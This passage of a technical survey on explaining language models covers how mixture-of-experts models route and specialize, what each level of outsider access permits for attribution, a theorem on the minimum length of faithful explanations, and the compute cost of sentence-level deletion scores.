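The scores were still useful for ranking tokens, beating random rankings in deletion tests for 91% of the generated tokens. Deletion scores avoid the problem because the router selects experts again in each run. The choice of what to hold fixed also affects results in models without experts. When Huang and Chan kept the original attention weights in their removal tests, several methods consistently beat raw attention, which had been among the best when the weights could change.

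Experts might also make a model easier to explain, if each has a recognisable function. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) compares mixture-of-experts models with ordinary ones, 12 models in total, using probes trained to detect 58 concepts. A single neuron inside an expert was often enough to detect a concept, whereas in ordinary models it usually took several. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the experts, because the researchers picked the best expert for each concept and tested it only on tokens that the router had already sent to it.

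A language model then labeled whole experts based on the passages where each had the largest effect. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas. For most experts, a second language model could use the label to identify passages where the expert was active, with an F1 score above 0.8.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found that the experts in gpt-oss-20b were only partly specialized. For each expert, they found the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. The 20 features fell into 11.3 groups on average. Random features would have fallen into about 16.6, and an expert with one narrow subject would have needed only one. Descriptions that combined several features predicted the router's choices with a score of 0.49, compared with 0.30 for descriptions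 based on token statistics, but still left much of the routing unexplained.

The newest study measures what experts contribute instead of when the router chooses them. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained sparse autoencoders on the summed output of a layer in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The strength of an active feature $i$ is then an exact sum over experts:

$$z_i=\sum_{j\in\text{chosen}} g_j\,(w_i\cdot u_j)+b_i$$

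where $w_i$ and $b_i$ belong to the autoencoder. If two experts have router weights of 0.5 and 0.2, and $w_i\cdot u_j$ is 4 for one and 1 for the other, they contribute 2 and 0.2. The first expert supplies 91% of the total, far more than its router weight suggests.

In the layer studied most closely, the expert that contributed most to a feature supplied 51% of its strength on average, although the largest router weight averaged only 23%. In each of the three layers examined, one or two experts dominated at least 85% of the features. Most experts concentrated on a few themes. For example, one concentrated on Java and Android, and another on web pages.

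These results can be reconciled, because a router may send an expert many kinds of text while the expert has a large effect on only a few of them. A label based on those few can accurately describe what the expert does but poorly predict when the router will choose it. The models also differ, and Herbst and colleagues found clearer labels in models that use a smaller share of their experts. None of the three studies explains a particular answer, which also requires knowing how experts in different layers affect one another. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) compared quick estimates of this influence with the effects of removing each source, and found rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.78 in ordinary mixture-of-experts models.

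### What outsiders can reach

In the table, each level of access includes everything in the rows above it.

| Access | What it makes possible | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Edited inputs, self-explanations, surrogates fitted to labels | Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's closed GPT models |
| Output probabilities | Measuring small effects in few runs; deletion scores and ContextCite, if the interface can score a given answer | Closed models whose provider returns probabilities |
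| Open weights | Gradients, relevance propagation, probes, sparse autoencoders, circuits, analysis of experts | Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, gpt-oss |
| Open training data | Searching the data, influence functions, retraining without chosen texts | OLMo, OLMoE |

A closed model has no permanent place in the first two rows, because its provider decides whether to return probabilities and can decide differently for each version. The difference matters a great deal for small effects. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of a label from 0.50 to 0.47. With probabilities, one run of each version shows this. With text only, one has to run each version $n$ times and count the labels, and the difference between the two shares has a standard error of about

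$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A difference of 0.03 is twice its standard error when $n$ is about 2,200 for each version. Counting doesn't work for long answers because a model almost never writes the same 1,000 tokens twice.

An interface that returns probabilities may still not be enough to compute deletion scores. If it returns them only for the tokens the model has just written, there is no direct way to score the original answer again after part of the input is deleted.

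Open weights remove these limits for anyone with enough hardware. Herbst and colleagues left out DeepSeek-V3, whose weights anyone can download, because they lacked the memory and computing power to run it. For closed models, the developer sets these limits and can give an auditor more access than it gives the public.

### The length of a complete explanation

Even with full access and unlimited computing power, a complete explanation might be too long to read. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) formalizes this as a theorem. Unlike the impossibility theorems for attribution scores, it applies to explanations of any form.

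They treat a model as a rule $Q(y\mid x)$ that gives the probability of each output $y$ for an input $x$. A completely faithful explanation $e_x$ is a text from which a fixed computer program can calculate all these probabilities for $x$ to any desired precision. The model's performance on a correct answer $y$ is $-\log_2 Q(y\mid x)$, which is 0 bits if the model gave the answer a probability of 1 and 1 bit if it gave it a probability of one half. The complexity of the answer, $C(y\mid x)$, is its conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces $y$ from $x$.

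If the explanation has $|e_x|$ characters, each of which takes up to $L$ bits, the theorem states that

$$-\log_2 Q(y\mid x)+L|e_x|+2\log_2\bigl(L|e_x|+1\bigr)\ \ge\ C(y\mid x)+c$$

The constant $c$ doesn't depend on the model, the input or the answer. The same inequality holds for averages over many inputs and answers. So if answers are complex and the model predicts them well, a completely faithful explanation must be long. Since no one can take in a very long explanation, Suzuki and Wang conclude that when a task is complex and the model performs it well, an explanation can't be both completely faithful and readable.

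The proof uses the explanation to compress the answer. Anyone who has the explanation can calculate the model's probabilities and then use a standard coding method to store $y$ in about $-\log_2 Q(y\mid x)$ bits. The explanation, this code and a fixed decoding program together form a program that outputs $y$, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest such program. The extra logarithm accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends.

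The theorem requires little for a single prediction, because a program can always produce an answer by containing a copy of it. $C(y\mid x)$ therefore can't exceed the answer's own length by more than a constant. For "positive" or "negative", that limit is one bit plus the constant, so the theorem isn't useful for a film-review classifier's labels.

The bound matters more when a model is certain of something that has no short description. Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 random digits and recites them on request. The digits contain about 3,320 bits, and the first term is almost zero. At 7 bits per character and ignoring $c$, the explanation must have at least 470 characters, which is about a paragraph and less than half the length of the recitation.

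The constant can't always be ignored, though. In the proof it is negative, and its magnitude grows with the length of the program that interprets explanations. A program that could turn ordinary English into exact probabilities might be enormous, and the inequality would then hold even for very short explanations. The complexity of real answers is also practically impossible to calculate. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that language is complex enough for the limit to matter, reasoning that nobody generated good text before large models existed.

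The theorem implies only that an explanation of a whole model must be at least about as long as the longest one needed for any single input. Common sense suggests that a complete explanation would be much longer. The code and parameters of an open-weight model are one complete explanation. In a model with 7 billion parameters of 8 bits each, the parameters alone come to 56 billion bits. Someone reading day and night at normal speed would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so they would need about 14 years to finish. The parameters are therefore too long to read in practice, but this doesn't prove that no shorter explanation exists.

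The natural reply is that nobody needs a complete explanation. A limited question, such as whether a higher income would have changed a bank's decision, can have a short and entirely true answer. Suzuki and Wang agree, and recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application. They also point out that a simple surrogate can be explained briefly and completely, but performs worse.

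This reply works well when someone knows what to ask, but less well for an auditor who wants to rule out every hidden influence, because a series of true answers can still miss the decisive factor. Checking every combination of facts in a written application is as impractical as computing exact Shapley values for a long text. Complexity is therefore a much larger obstacle to showing that a model has no unwanted behaviour than to answering a particular question about it.

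### The cost of explaining one long answer

Suppose a model has read a prompt of 10,000 tokens (500 sentences of 20 tokens each) and written an answer of 1,000 tokens. We want a deletion score for every sentence of the prompt, with the original answer kept fixed. We assume the hardware reads 10,000 tokens per second, writes 50 per second and does one run at a time. These are round numbers chosen for the example.

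With $u$ units, a prompt of $P$ tokens and an answer of $m$, there are $u+1$ runs. Together they process

$$u(P+m)+m$$

tokens, since the deletions remove each prompt token exactly once. For 500 sentences this is 501 runs and about 5.5 million tokens, which take 9 minutes. A decoder-only model can do better. Its vectors for the text before a deleted sentence don't change, so the program can store them and process only what comes after. This nearly halves the work.

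| What the program deletes | Runs | Tokens processed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sentence, reusing the earlier text | 501 | 3.0 million | 5 minutes |
| Each sentence | 501 | 5.5 million | 9 minutes |
| Each token | 10,001 | 110 million | 3 hours |
| Each sentence and each pair of sentences | 125,251 | 1.4 billion | 38 hours |

Each run returns a probability for every token of the answer, so the same 501 runs also show which parts of the answer depend on which sentences. If the model had written 20,000 tokens of reasoning before its answer, and the program kept that reasoning fixed, testing the sentences one at a time would take 26 minutes instead of 9. This calculation is impossible if the provider hides the reasoning.

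With text-only access, the model has to write a new answer for each version of the prompt. Each answer takes about 21 seconds, so 501 versions take almost 3 hours. One sampled answer per version isn't enough, and 20 per version take more than two days. Someone still has to decide how to compare the answers.

A larger model makes each run slower but doesn't increase any of these run counts. If each token took ten times as long to process, the fastest option would take 50 minutes instead of 5. In a mixture-of-experts model, the computation per token depends mostly on the parameters in use, though the hardware still has to store all of them. More efficient attribution algorithms can reduce the number of runs further.

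Producing the original answer takes 21 seconds under these assumptions, so even the fastest option in the table takes about 14 times as long. That is practical for a disputed medical or credit decision, but hardly for every answer a popular chatbot gives.
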